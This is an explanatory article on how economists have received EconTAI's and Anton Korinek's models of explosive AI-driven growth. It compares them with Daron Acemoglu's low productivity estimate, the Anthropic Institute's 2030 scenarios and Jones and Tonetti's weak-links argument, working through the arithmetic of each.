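# How economists have received EconTAI's scenarios of explosive growth from AI

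## EconTAI and the models behind its growth scenarios

The Economics of Transformative AI Initiative (EconTAI) is a research centre at the University of Virginia (UVA). Its economists study what would happen to growth, wages and public policy if artificial intelligence came to match or exceed human abilities. Its founder, Anton Korinek, has co-written several models in which AI lifts economic growth far above its historical rate, in some cases with the rate itself climbing year after year. Most economists are sceptical. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, for instance, calculated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points to annual growth, as Phillips and Korinek (2026) recount in the notes to their podcast episode *Will AI transform economic growth?*

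### The initiative and its people

Korinek spent his early career on financial crises and turned to AI in 2015. He launched EconTAI in August 2025, according to Sablik's interview *Anton Korinek* (2025) in a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. UVA's College of Arts & Sciences supported the launch, and two other UVA economists, Basil Halperin and Lee Lockwood, took part from the start. The college's announcement, *UVA Economics Professor Named to TIME’s List of Most Influential People*, described EconTAI as the first research centre dedicated to preparing the economy for AI at or above human level. *UVA professor named to list of most influential people in AI*, from the university's news service, UVA Today, made the narrower and more defensible claim that EconTAI was the first such centre at UVA.

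Korinek was the sole faculty director at first. By September 2026 he was co-director, according to *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, a university profile (Cole 2026). The other co-director is Lockwood, who works on public finance and social insurance. The pension provider TIAA lists him as co-director on its page about him as a past winner of its research prize. Korinek told Cole that the initiative aims at "not yesterday's AI, but tomorrow's AI".

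EconTAI teaches people to plan for rapid progress in AI through workshops across UVA, where faculty and students from any field consider how it would affect their own subject. It also helped write the scenarios for the *Transformative AI Scenario Planning Workshop*, held by Societal AI at UVA on 28 March 2026, where participants split into groups on education, economic policy, industry, and society and culture. These scenarios are prompts for discussion, and no one has published equations behind them.

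Korinek also has ties to Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He joined its Economic Advisory Council in June 2025, and in March 2026 the company hired him for its new Anthropic Institute (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic describes him as on leave from his UVA professorship and leading an effort on how transformative AI could reshape economic activity. He has tried to keep the roles apart, stating on the slides for his June 2026 keynote at the Bank of England that the views were his own and rested on research at UVA (Korinek, 2026, *Transformative AI*). Readers may still want to keep the affiliation in mind, since an AI company has a stake in how much people expect from AI.

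Most of the work that people now associate with EconTAI predates its launch. Korinek's survey of growth theory with Philip Trammell first appeared in October 2023, and his scenario paper with Donghyun Suh in March 2024. Even the newest of the three main papers, on automated AI research, existed as a set of slides in April 2025, four months before the launch (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues 2025, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*). Two of that paper's four authors have no post at UVA.

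### Terms and growth arithmetic

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. Some definitions are broader, such as OpenAI's, which Korinek quoted to Sablik. It covers "most economically valuable work", so it includes physical labour and requires good robots. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AGI would be one example, and a collection of powerful but narrower systems could be another.

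A scenario is what a model implies if its stated assumptions hold, while a forecast is what its author expects to happen. The two are easy to confuse when both give a number of years.

Readers can also easily confuse a total gain over ten years with an annual growth rate. An economy that grows 2% a year is 1.22 times as large after a decade. Adding Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to each year's growth makes it about 1.23 times as large, so output is roughly 0.7% higher at the end of the decade than it would otherwise have been. At 18% a year, the economy would be 5.2 times as large after ten years and would double about every four years instead of every thirty-five.

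Economists use "explosive growth" to mean either a growth rate that rises far above the historical one and then holds steady at, say, 18%, or one that keeps rising, which mathematicians call superexponential growth. Trammell and Korinek's models produce either, depending on the assumptions.

### Machines that build machines

Growth theory has long rested on two regularities that the economist Nicholas Kaldor identified in 1957. In industrial countries, output per person has grown at a roughly constant rate over long periods, and the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, has also stayed roughly constant. In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek ask what it would take for AI to break these patterns. They point out that steady growth looks less like a general rule over a longer span of history, because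 the world's growth rate clearly rose with the Industrial Revolution.

The models start from a standard production function, Y = F(AK, BL), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, and A and B measure how productive technology makes capital and labour respectively. At present capital and labour are complements, so a second excavator is of little use without a second driver. Saving can increase the stock of capital indefinitely, but not the number of workers. Labour therefore limits growth, and long-run growth has to come from technology that raises B by making each worker more productive. In rich countries B has risen by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

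Now suppose that AI and robots can do anything a worker does. In the simplest version capital replaces labour perfectly, and the function becomes

Y = AK + BL.

Here A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If people save a fraction s of output and machines do not wear out, the stock of machines eventually grows at the rate s × A. If people save a fifth of output and A is one half, the stock grows by 10% a year, even without new inventions. Growth continues because part of what the machines produce becomes more machines, and no scarce input slows this process.

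If technology also raises A, growth becomes superexponential. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. If the robots then quadrupled in the third year, one robot would have become 24, compared with eight under steady doubling. Trammell and Korinek also check whether people might stop this acceleration by saving less as they grow richer. Under the usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop it.

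The labour share in this economy is BL / (AK + BL), and it heads to zero as machines accumulate. That alone does not settle what happens to wages. If workers receive 60% of an output of 100, they earn 60 between them; if they receive 1% of an output of 10,000, they earn 100. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could go either way:

- If machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people, wages rise quickly. Machines become so plentiful that even a slight complementarity makes human work more valuable.
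- If machines are perfect substitutes, extra machines do nothing for wages, which grow only at the old slow rate of B.
- Wages can fall if better robots draw capital away from the equipment that human workers use. In one of their examples, wages rise only if productivity in the part of the economy that employs people grows faster than α/(1−α) times the growth of robot efficiency, where α is equipment's share of income in that part. With α at one third, it has to grow more than half as fast.

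They compare the arrival of robots to immigration. Immigrants with the same skills as natives leave wages unchanged once investment has caught up. Immigrants with different skills make natives better off overall, though workers in some occupations lose. The comparison fails in a third case.

Trammell and Korinek add a fixed factor to the model to represent land, energy and minerals, which machines cannot copy. They give it 5% of income, about the upper end of what natural resources earn now. Growth then stops accelerating and settles at a constant rate, which is the growth rate of technology divided by the fixed factor's share. Dividing by 0.05 means multiplying by 20. In today's economy, where labour is the scarce input and capital earns about a third of income, the same formula multiplies by only 1.5. So technology that improves by 1% a year would yield growth of 1.5% before full automation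 and 20% after it. This is explosive growth in the first sense only, though someone living through it would hardly notice the difference. The calculation assumes that the resource share stays at 5%. If natural resources are harder to replace than that implies, their share of income rises and they eventually limit output.

Another result has more to do with whether full automation happens than with when. If robots that could do all human work existed but were too expensive to use, and never became cheaper, ordinary technological progress would still raise wages until hiring a person cost more than building a robot. Firms would then build robots. Trammell and Korinek conclude that a period of rapid growth and a collapsing labour share will probably arrive eventually, even if nothing in current data suggests that it is near. This conclusion depends on such robots being possible at some finite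 cost.

### Why wages can collapse

Korinek and Suh model the path towards AGI in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, which UVA Darden's *Anton Korinek* page lists as a working paper of March 2024. In their task-based model, production consists of many small tasks of differing complexity, each done by people or by machines. As technology advances, machines take over the simple tasks first and then the more complex ones.

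The path of wages then depends on whether there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks humans can do. If there is no limit, and a large amount of valuable work always remains beyond the reach of machines, people can keep moving to more complex tasks, and wages may rise forever even though automation never stops. If there is a limit, machines eventually pass it and so reach AGI, and wages collapse.

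Wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of capital. When machines take over a task, the people who did it move into the remaining tasks, which pushes pay down. Meanwhile, the growing stock of capital makes those tasks scarcer relative to everything else, which pushes pay up. Wages rise if automation is slow enough for capital to keep up, but if automation is fast, they can start to fall before machines can do every task.

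After full automation, workers have no remaining tasks to crowd into. No employer will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same job, so the machine's cost caps the wage. Korinek gave Sablik an extreme example, in which robots do everything a human can for a penny a day. People might still work for meaning or companionship, but hardly for the money. Output keeps growing because the machines keep multiplying, so the same scenario can combine very high growth with very low wages.

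Korinek and Suh allow that workers and the owners of every other factor of production may gain if automation also speeds up productivity growth in general. They add that scarce inputs that nobody can reproduce make the fall in wages worse.

When Korinek speaks to general audiences, he reduces the uncertainty to three futures, according to UVA Darden's summary of one of his talks. In the first, generative AI raises productivity modestly, much as the internet did. In the second, AGI arrives gradually over 10 to 20 years, and in the third it arrives within two to five. In the task model, these futures differ in whether machines can eventually do every human task, and how soon. Korinek and Suh take both as inputs and work out the consequences for wages and output, but their equations don't show which inputs are right.

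### Machines that improve machines

In the models described so far, the modeller chooses how fast technology improves. The second channel is research. If AI can do research, better technology produces more and better researchers, who improve technology further. Trammell and Korinek are more guarded about this channel than about the first. In the 2025 revision they conclude that automating research would speed up the transformation but might not bring it about alone, because research may run into limits.

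In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper from May 2026, Tom Davidson, Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Korinek set out to find the exact conditions for such growth. Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation, and Houlden was at the London School of Economics when the project began. The four authors' question came from the AI industry. In the 2025 slides, they quoted a writer who argued that automating AI research would be "enough", since automated engineers could then solve every remaining problem in automating everything else.

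The paper builds on what economists call semi-endogenous growth theory, in which new ideas come from research effort but get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. A version with a single technology shows the logic:

g = R^λ / A^β

Here g is the growth rate of the technology, A is its current level and R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If R consists of human researchers whose number grows at rate n, growth settles at λn/β, so progress continues only as long as the research workforce keeps expanding.

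The number of transistors on a computer chip, for example, has doubled about every two years, and according to Phillips and Korinek's figures, sustaining that pace has required roughly 8% more scientists each year. These rates imply a ratio λ/β of between four and five.

If machines do the research, effort R no longer depends on population but on the technology itself, say as A^φ, where φ is the strength of the feedback. Substituting this into the equation gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λφ − β). If λφ is smaller than β, each improvement makes the next one slower and growth fades. If the two are equal, the growth rate is constant. If λφ is larger, each improvement makes the next one faster, and growth is explosive in the second sense of the term.

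Davidson and colleagues derive a condition for explosive growth in a network of research fields, where progress in one field raises the productivity of research in others. Their model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software helps engineers design better chips, better chips run more AI researchers, and both speed up technology in general. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. A field that falls short of the threshold alone can therefore still be part of a system that crosses it. Their analysis thus goes beyond the plans of the AI laboratories, which concentrate on software.

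They then ran a simulation fitted to recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% of research automated in the other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that a quantity in its equations becomes infinite at a finite date. No real economy can reach infinity, so the sensible reading is that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

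The single-technology equation also shows that small differences in the inputs can greatly change such a date. If ε = λφ − β is positive, the time to the singularity is 1/(ε × g₀), where g₀ is the technology's initial growth rate. With an illustrative g₀ of 50% a year, the singularity comes after four years if ε is 0.5 and after twenty if ε is 0.1. If ε is slightly below zero, it never comes. Economists would have to measure λ, φ and β very precisely to tell these cases apart, and φ describes a kind of research that barely existed until recently.

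In September 2026 Korinek summed up the paper more dramatically for Cole, saying that full automation of AI research might bring "a really significant growth explosion within as little as three years". That is half the time in the paper's abstract, and the profile does not give the settings that produce it. "As little as" suggests the fast end of a range. Any such figure depends on several conditions all being met. AI has to take over all of AI research, which is much more than helping human researchers with most of it. The feedback has to exceed diminishing returns, and keep doing so as the technology moves far beyond the range in which anyone has measured it. Automation also has to make some progress outside software. Where some tasks resist automation, machines have to take over the rest fast enough to compensate. Davidson and colleagues state this last condition themselves, and many growth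 economists doubt it will be met.

### From scenario to forecast

These models help rule out inconsistent views about growth. Anyone who accepts that machines could one day do all work at a reasonable cost, but still expects growth of 2% a year, now has to say which of the models' assumptions fails. Before this literature existed, people could hold both views without noticing the tension. The models also show that growth depends mainly on how easily machines can replace people and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

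The models cannot show whether or when AI will replace people to the degree they assume. Trammell and Korinek say that they offer no probabilities. In the 2023 version, they referred readers who wanted a probability to Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who estimated a roughly 50% chance that growth would rise at least tenfold if AGI arrived this century. That estimate is a judgement about the world and could not have been derived from the survey's models.

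Korinek also makes forecasts. He told Sablik his best guess was that the leading laboratories were "not too wrong" about their timelines, but he recommended scenario planning because nobody can be sure. He may be right about the timing, but the growth models don't support his forecast, because the models assume that AGI will arrive.

Evidence would have to come from the economy. In his Bank of England slides, Korinek listed early signs of a take-off, among them a surge of money, chips and talent into AI, followed by rapid progress in other sciences and a fall in the relative value of cognitive work. The first is plainly visible. Korinek told Cole that by some measures AI production has been growing by more than 2,000% a year, but that in the broad macroeconomic statistics "you can't really see AI anywhere yet".

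## Acemoglu's estimate and why it is so much lower

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, estimated in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He took experiments on how much time existing AI tools save and scaled the results up to the whole US economy, whereas Trammell and Korinek ask what would follow if machines could do all human work.

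The figures below come from the version of this paper that the journal *Economic Policy* published online in 2024. Many economists cite it as Acemoglu (2025) because it belongs to the journal's 2025 volume. The April 2024 draft had a headline figure of 0.71%, which people still repeat. That figure appears in the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on an economics blog.

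### The calculation

Acemoglu relies on Hulten's theorem, which relates cost savings to total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined. If firms find a cheaper way to carry out an activity, TFP rises by the percentage saved times that activity's share of GDP. For example, a 10% saving in an activity that makes up 5% of GDP raises TFP by 0.5%. Acemoglu therefore has to estimate how much of the economy AI will affect within ten years and by what percentage it will cut costs there.

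Acemoglu starts with the share of work that AI could affect at all, which he puts at 20%. He uses ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, who asked the AI model GPT-4 to rate how much of each task AI could do, based on some 19,000 task descriptions from a database of US occupations. The ratings allow for new software built on current models. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed if its rating is above 50%, and weights each occupation by its total wages.

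Firms won't automate a task if doing so costs more than it saves. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that 23% of the tasks exposed to computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, would be worth automating within ten years. Acemoglu applied this figure to every kind of AI because he had no other source, and conceded that this was "not an innocuous step". Multiplying 20% by 23% gives 4.6% of the economy.

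For the saving on each task he averaged two experiments. In one, ChatGPT helped people finish short writing assignments 40% faster. In the other, an AI assistant helped customer service staff resolve queries 14% faster. The average is 27%. He left out a third experiment, in which programmers worked 56% faster, because the assignment was unusually well defined and the tool had trained on very similar material. Since wages make up only about 53.5% of costs in the affected industries, a 27% saving on labour is a 14.4% saving overall. The full calculation is:

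0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

Acemoglu's estimate is 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.064 percentage points a year. Adding the programming experiment raises it to 0.89%. If the cost of AI falls fast enough to make 30% of exposed tasks worth automating, the estimate is about 0.9%.

Acemoglu then lowers the estimate, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Easy tasks, such as keeping equipment records, have a simple rule to follow and a result that anyone can check, while hard tasks, such as diagnosing a patient, depend on context and have no clear measure of success. With the help of a machine-learning classifier, he classes about 73% of the exposed work as easy. For the rest he assumes a labour saving of 7%, half of what the customer service experiment found. This brings the TFP gain down to 0.53%. He acknowledges that the 7% is a guess, but it has little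 effect on the total, which would still be about 0.48% if AI saved no labour on hard tasks.

GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity leads firms to invest. If the capital stock grows in proportion to TFP, GDP is 0.93% to 1.16% higher after ten years, with the lower figure allowing for hard tasks. A large investment boom would raise the gain to between 1.4% and 1.56%. Acemoglu points out that the extra investment comes out of consumption, so people gain less than the GDP figures suggest.

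He regards even the 0.66% as an upper bound, partly because firms were slow to adopt AI. He cited data showing that fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in it in 2019. That figure is now badly out of date, and so are the tools in the experiments he relied on, where writers used ChatGPT-3.5 and programmers used an assistant built on GPT-3. His calculation is a reasonable estimate of what the AI of about 2023 would do once it had spread through the economy, but as a forecast for 2034 it also assumes that better models will change its inputs very little.

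### What the estimate leaves out

Acemoglu lists four ways AI could raise productivity. It could take over tasks from people, help people with tasks they keep, improve tasks machines already do, or create new tasks. His estimate covers only the first two. He leaves out useful new tasks because they are hard to measure and because he thinks the industry is more interested in automation and in making money from personal data. He does make a rough calculation for harmful new tasks, in which new uses of AI in social media, digital advertising and cyber-attacks add 2% to GDP while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72%.

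He also leaves out faster scientific progress because he thinks AI is unlikely to bring large scientific advances within ten years. He writes that nobody can completely rule out AI that quickly transforms the whole economy, but that there is no evidence of it so far and his paper does not address it. He makes no estimates beyond ten years.

These omissions explain more of the gap with Korinek than any of the inputs do. Explosive growth in Korinek's models comes from feedback, with machines building more machines or improving the technology behind them. Acemoglu's formula has no feedback and gives a level effect, meaning a one-time rise in output after which growth returns to its earlier rate. Even if AI could do every task in the economy and cut labour costs to zero, the formula would give a one-time TFP gain of 53.5%. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes and isn't suitable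 for one this large.

In a footnote, Acemoglu writes that Korinek and Suh "predict" a doubling of GDP over ten years in their baseline case and a 300% increase in a more aggressive one. Korinek and Suh offered these as scenarios that depend on AGI arriving, not as forecasts.

### A tenfold difference from the same formula

Economists who accept Acemoglu's method can still get a much larger number. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, reread the evidence behind each of his inputs and chose higher values. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, lists both sets. Aghion and Bunel put the exposed share at 60% (Acemoglu uses 20%), the profitable share at 50% (23%), the labour saving at 40% (27%), and the labour share at 57% (53.5%). Multiplying these values gives a TFP gain of 6.8% over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

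None of these changes alone would produce a tenfold gap. Raising the exposed share to 60% increases Acemoglu's result from 0.66% to 2.0%. Raising the profitable share as well increases it to 4.3%, and adding the larger labour saving brings it to 6.4%. Errors in the inputs also multiply, so moderate errors in the same direction on each one will make the final estimate far too low or far too high. The profitable share is the most doubtful input, because Acemoglu's value comes from a study of computer vision and most of the AI now used in offices works with text and code.

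Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate without task data. They compared AI with earlier technological revolutions and got 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. In *Miracle or Myth*, an OECD paper, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) combined task-level evidence with likely adoption rates and a model of how industries buy from one another, and got 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth. Acemoglu's figure is therefore low even among economists who are not considering AGI. But even the highest of these estimates would leave growth within the range that rich countries have experienced before.

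### The "25-fold" gap

Popular accounts often compare Acemoglu's estimate with Korinek's scenarios. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a guest commentary, described the gap between Acemoglu's 0.71% and the 18% growth that Korinek's scenarios reach as a 25-fold difference. But the 0.71% is total TFP growth over ten years, while the 18% is GDP growth in a single year.

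To compare the two figures properly, both have to be expressed as annual GDP growth. Acemoglu converts a 0.71% rise in TFP to about 1.2% of GDP over the decade, or 0.12 percentage points a year. Growth of 18% is 16 percentage points above the usual 2%, so it adds roughly 130 times as much annual growth. The difference in the size of the economy is smaller. After ten years, it would be about four times as large with 18% growth as under Acemoglu's estimate.

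Acemoglu forecasts what AI will do by about 2034, while Korinek's 18% is what a model implies if AGI arrives, so even a correct ratio doesn't measure how far the two economists disagree. Someone who thinks AGI is more than ten years away could accept both numbers. Acemoglu's calculation also doesn't cover what happens after its ten years, though the commentary describes the dispute as being about whether AI's current limitations are permanent.

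### One model for both views

In September 2026 Korinek, Charles Jones and three co-authors published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which traces how AI might affect the US economy up to 2030. Their model can reproduce Acemoglu's result or a far larger one, depending on the inputs. Jones is the growth economist whose 1995 model underlies much of the later work on research and growth. The Anthropic Institute, not EconTAI, produced the paper, which attaches no probabilities to its scenarios.

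The model divides workers into a cognitive group (management, professional, sales and office jobs, about 62% of employment) and everyone else. AI affects only the cognitive group. The model does not include advanced robots, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. Its core calculation is much like Acemoglu's. It multiplies the share of tasks AI affects by how often people actually use AI for those tasks, the gain from each use and the labour share. The table gives the main inputs and the results at the start of 2030.

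| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI does or assists the work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
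| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario, the most cautious of the three, is close to Acemoglu's calculation with the numbers lightly rounded. Its 35% productivity gain means a cost saving of about 26%, and his was 27%. TFP rises by 0.7%, almost exactly his total, but over the six years from 2024 to 2030 rather than his ten, so even this scenario is faster than Acemoglu expects. Korinek and colleagues describe its 1.6% gain in GDP as only slightly higher than his estimate. That is true of the 1.4% to 1.56% he gets with an investment boom, but 1.6% is about 70% above the 0.93% he gets without one after allowing for hard tasks.

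They compare the substantial scenario with forecasts by banks and consultancies and with Aghion and Bunel, and the extreme scenario with work on AGI, including Korinek and Suh's. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all tasks in the economy, or nearly half of cognitive work. More than half of the extra GDP comes from additional machines and computers, which are needed to do work that people used to do. The result therefore depends on how readily investors supply that capital. Under their alternative assumptions, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% to 43% higher.

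All three scenarios use an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which measures how far the economy shifts towards a task when it gets cheaper. If AI halves the price of a task, firms buy only about 41% more of it, so their total spending on it falls. Spending moves towards the tasks that people still do, which become bottlenecks that limit total output because they are hard to automate or replace. This is also why, compared with an economy without AI, pay outside cognitive work rises by 34% in the extreme scenario while cognitive pay falls by 11.5%. Acemoglu also uses 0.5 when he works out the effects of AI on wages, so the elasticity doesn't explain the gap between his estimate and the extreme scenario. Published estimates of the elasticity range from below one to above one.

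The model's starting values also bear on Acemoglu's forecast. The authors assume that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of tasks and that people used it for 10% of the work in those tasks, or 1.4% of all work. Acemoglu's figure for the whole decade is 4.6%. The two measures are not identical, but comparing them suggests that AI reached nearly a third of Acemoglu's figure in about two years. The 14% comes from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. The 10% is the authors' judgement, informed by a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of US firms reported using AI in late 2025. Both assumptions are uncertain, and neither measures how much money using AI saves.

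### Why the model cannot explode

In the model, AI does very little for innovation by 2030, which seems to count against the idea of explosive growth. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas (the model's measure of general technological knowledge) is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI.

Research receives a set share of GDP, so when AI raises GDP by about a third, the research budget also rises by about a third. Because ideas get harder to find, a permanent increase of that size eventually raises the stock of ideas by only about 10%. Most of that gain takes decades to arrive, so little of it arrives by 2030.

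However, the model leaves out the technological feedback that drives the results of Davidson and colleagues. In the model, new ideas make human work more productive but do not improve AI, whose abilities follow a preset path. Korinek and colleagues say that the model therefore cannot generate a singularity, and that its innovation effects are probably a lower bound. The 0.6% is therefore not evidence against an explosion.

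The extreme scenario may depend on the feedback that the equations omit. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that accompanies the paper, explains that AI would probably have to improve itself repeatedly to become so capable by 2030. Any such feedback is therefore already included in the model's inputs, and the model adds only how quickly the rest of the economy would respond. The 15.4% growth rate is explosive only in the sense of being far above historical rates. It comes from the steep part of S-shaped adoption curves, and if those curves continued past 2030, growth would slow again as AI ran out of cognitive tasks to take over.

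Acemoglu and other economists commented on a draft. Their comments led to changes, including separate wages for the two groups of workers, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest one understated what the data already show, and more than one argued that the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Anthropic does not reveal who made which criticism, so readers can't infer Acemoglu's view of the scenarios from his name in the acknowledgements.

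### Acemoglu's position in 2026

Acemoglu has kept to his estimate in interviews. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reported in June that Acemoglu still expected a TFP gain of about 0.55% over the next decade, with AI profitably automating about 5% of tasks and GDP rising by 1% or 1.5%. The 0.55% is the April 2024 draft's figure for hard tasks, unchanged after two years of better models, although the decade it covers now seems to start later.

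Acemoglu takes the technology seriously. In August he told Lichtenberg that to still think AI merely parrots text, you must "have your head in the sand", and he praised its work on mathematical proofs (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*). But he sees little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding, and notes that employment in customer service has barely changed. Employment is an imperfect test, because a company can use AI to answer more queries with the same staff. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whose customer service experiment supplied one of the inputs to Acemoglu's estimate, expects substantially larger productivity gains.

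Acemoglu said in June that "we really, really need something close to AGI" for very large gains from automation. Korinek's models depend on the same condition. Acemoglu doubts that AGI is close because current systems still fail at too much of what real jobs involve. Korinek, however, thinks the AI laboratories' short timelines may be roughly right.

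## What growth economists object to, and the replies

Acemoglu mostly doubts that AI will be capable enough to cause explosive growth. Several growth economists think it will be extremely capable but still expect growth to pick up slowly, because output also depends on work that AI can't yet do.

### Weak links

Suppose ten people make chairs. Each does one of ten steps, and together they finish ten chairs a day. Machines then take over nine of the steps and can do them for a thousand chairs a day. If the tenth step still needs a skilled person, who can do it for only ten chairs a day, the workshop makes no more chairs than before. If the other nine people can learn that step, output rises to a hundred a day and stops there, however fast the machines become.

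Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied this reasoning to AI. They built on William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of GDP while slow-growing ones expand. Growth then depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve. If research also has essential steps that are hard to improve, they can prevent explosive growth even when AI does much of the research.

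Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on these bottlenecks, which they call weak links. They start by asking how much GDP would rise if AI could do certain tasks in unlimited amounts:

New GDP / old GDP = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is those tasks' share of GDP, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which was 0.5 in the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. When σ is below one, every task is essential. The table applies the formula to three cases and gives GDP as a multiple of its present level.

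| Tasks that AI does without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, so unlimited cognitive work raises GDP by less than a fifth. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post about an essay by Jones, gives the same increase, but for automating half of all economic inputs. With σ at 0.3, the formula gives an increase of 35% for automating half of inputs and 19% for automating a third.

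The calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out whatever displaced office workers would produce in new jobs. In the chair workshop, that omitted output accounted for the difference between ten chairs and a hundred. The calculation also gives a change in the level of output without specifying how long that change would take. A 19% gain would add about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth if spread over twenty years, and about nine if spread over two.

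Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, supports the argument with history. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. People with a desktop computer have access to 100 million times more transistors than people did in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what the computer should calculate. Jones nevertheless considers it "distinctly possible" that AI will speed up growth, and he is one of Korinek's co-authors on the Anthropic Institute paper.

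### How fast the weak links give way

To estimate the timing, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several US industries and estimate how much of each was automated in different years, a step they call "heroic". They conclude that machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In US business as a whole, machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs. Most past growth therefore came from handing more tasks to machines. If automation had stopped spreading in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in TFP since then would not have happened.

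They then simulate the future with a model in which automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. That income gain was 19% in the January draft by Jones and Tonetti and 15% in Jones's slides from May, so the exact figure is not settled.

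In a second simulation, all machines improve as fast as machines in the computer industry have improved. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040 (13% in the May slides). Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the usual US rate, so its dates are probably too early even if the mechanism is right.

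The slow simulation also leads to very high growth, but the economy takes a very long time to get there. The long-run rate is Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth of 1% a year and Φ measures the strength of the feedback. Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95, which gives 19% a year, slightly more than the 18% in Korinek's scenarios. With Φ at 0.90 the rate would be 9%, and with Φ above one growth would explode. The data don't allow such a precise estimate of Φ. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of past automation by a factor of two, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

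Jones and Tonetti agree with Korinek that the limit no longer applies once machines can also do the remaining tasks. The dispute is about when that will happen. Much of the remaining work is physical, and Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building and caring for a patient with dementia at night.

Two direct replies came from outside EconTAI. In one, a personal blog post titled *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. He thinks robots will match a typical person at general physical work by around 2030, whereas he reads Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation as putting this in the 2040s or later. He attributes nearly all of the disagreement to this difference in dates. After robots reach that point, he argues, growth would be limited by things like energy, and no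 longer by the difficulty of replacing people. This explains the dispute well, but his evidence for the date is weaker. He relies largely on the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, which measures cognitive work, and assumes that physical work will follow.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model has one stock of ideas that improves all tasks, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks, where they could make the most money. Coey adds that the model can't represent AI that improves AI in particular, and that its inputs come from decades when nothing like current AI existed, but admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. The first criticism seems the strongest, because higher wages in the model encourage firms to automate but don't redirect research.

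Other models give faster growth well before full automation. *AI and explosive growth redux*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, describes a simulation in which growth may exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. That result also depends on how much the tasks not yet automated hold back the rest of the economy.

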